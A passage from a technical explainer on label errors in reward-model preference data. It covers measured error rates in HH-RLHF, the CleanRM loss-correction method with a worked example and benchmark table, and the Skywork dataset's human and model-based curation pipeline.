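This is strong evidence that the method can direct reviewers to wrong labels. It is a poor basis for correcting labels automatically, because reversing the 100 labels in the first row would fix 47 and spoil 38. It also doesn't show high recall. If 13% of the 15,000 labels in the length sample were wrong, the top 100 pairs contained only 2.4% of the roughly 1,950 errors.

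The random samples also provide measured error rates for HH-RLHF of 13% and 33%. The difference is larger than sampling error would explain, but the samples came from different parts of the dataset. The sample with the 33% rate came from conversations with later models, whose answers may have been harder to tell apart. Yeh and colleagues found a 25% error rate in a sample that also included harmlessness data.

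### Correcting the loss with a few clean labels

*CleanRM* (Pan et al., October 2026) is a method that uses clean labels to estimate an error rate for each example, which is impossible with noisy labels alone. Each example is a single answer labeled good or bad, and the researchers leave pairs of answers for future work.

For each answer, let a be the probability that a good answer gets the label "bad", and b the probability that a bad answer gets the label "good". Let L(good) and L(bad) be the model's ordinary losses for the two labels. The corrected losses are

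label "good": [(1 − b)L(good) − aL(bad)] / (1 − a − b)

label "bad": [(1 − a)L(bad) − bL(good)] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose a = 0.2, b = 0.1, and the model gives an answer an 80% probability of being good. The ordinary losses are 0.22 for the label "good" and 1.61 for the label "bad", and the corrected ones are −0.17 and 1.81. If the answer is good, its label is "good" 80% of the time and "bad" 20% of the time. The average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.17) + 0.2 × 1.81 = 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label.

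The correction therefore works on average without identifying which labels are wrong. It assumes that a + b is less than 1 and becomes unstable as the sum approaches 1. With a = b = 0.45, it multiplies one ordinary loss by 5.5 and the other by −4.5, so a small error in the estimated rates can have a large effect.

A small network estimates the rates a and b for each noisy answer, and the method uses these rates to infer the true label. It then matches the noisy answers with clean ones that have similar content, and adjusts the network until the inferred labels agree as closely as possible with the clean labels. The proof that this finds the right rates assumes that every answer has very similar clean answers, both good and bad. This assumption is hard to meet with a small clean set, and it fails wherever similar answers all deserve the same label.

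Pan and colleagues used 5% of the training data as the clean set, at most about 1,850 answers for HelpSteer. They planted errors in the rest at rates that varied between answers. The table gives R² on clean test data. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
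| SelectiveRM, without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best earlier method with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

TrainRef did only slightly better than SelectiveRM, so clean labels alone were not enough for a large gain. CleanRM's separate error rates mattered more, since replacing them with one rate for the whole dataset lowered its R² on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.100. On UltraFeedback, R² stayed above 0.47 with only a fifth of the clean labels and a 20% error rate.

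As in the SelectiveRM tests, the clean labels were the datasets' original labels, so the results don't show whether those labels were right. The paper also gives no precision or recall for finding individual errors. To use the method on a real dataset, researchers would need clean labels from experts, and any bias in those labels would bias the estimated error rates.

### Human checks on a 40-million-pair dataset

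The Skywork project combined most of these sources of evidence on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million after curation. In the first stage, which covered about 1 million pairs, human annotators labeled a "gold" set under the strict protocol. Language models labeled a larger "silver" set, using similar gold pairs as examples.

The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the human-labeled gold pairs. For each gold pair the model misranked, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked data for language models to label. For pairs it ranked correctly, they retrieved fewer the more confident it was. They then retrained the model and repeated the process, for eight rounds in all. The researchers thus used the human labels to focus on the kinds of pairs the reward model got wrong, including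 those where it had learned a shared mistake.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and had no human review. One filter kept every label that the best reward model agreed with and sent only the contradicted ones to language models. Any error that the reward model shared with the labels would pass this filter. A second filter used a separate reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. It kept a label only if that model and either the language models or the best reward model agreed with it.

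Liu and colleagues also reversed discarded labels and added those pairs back. This raised the average score of their 8-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the reversed labels were useful for training. They say that not all of the 14 million discarded pairs were wrong or useless, so the share discarded, 35% of the collection, is not the error rate. They also say they lacked the budget to verify the reversed labels. Blind relabeling of 200 random discarded pairs and 200 random retained ones would give a first estimate of the error rate in each group.
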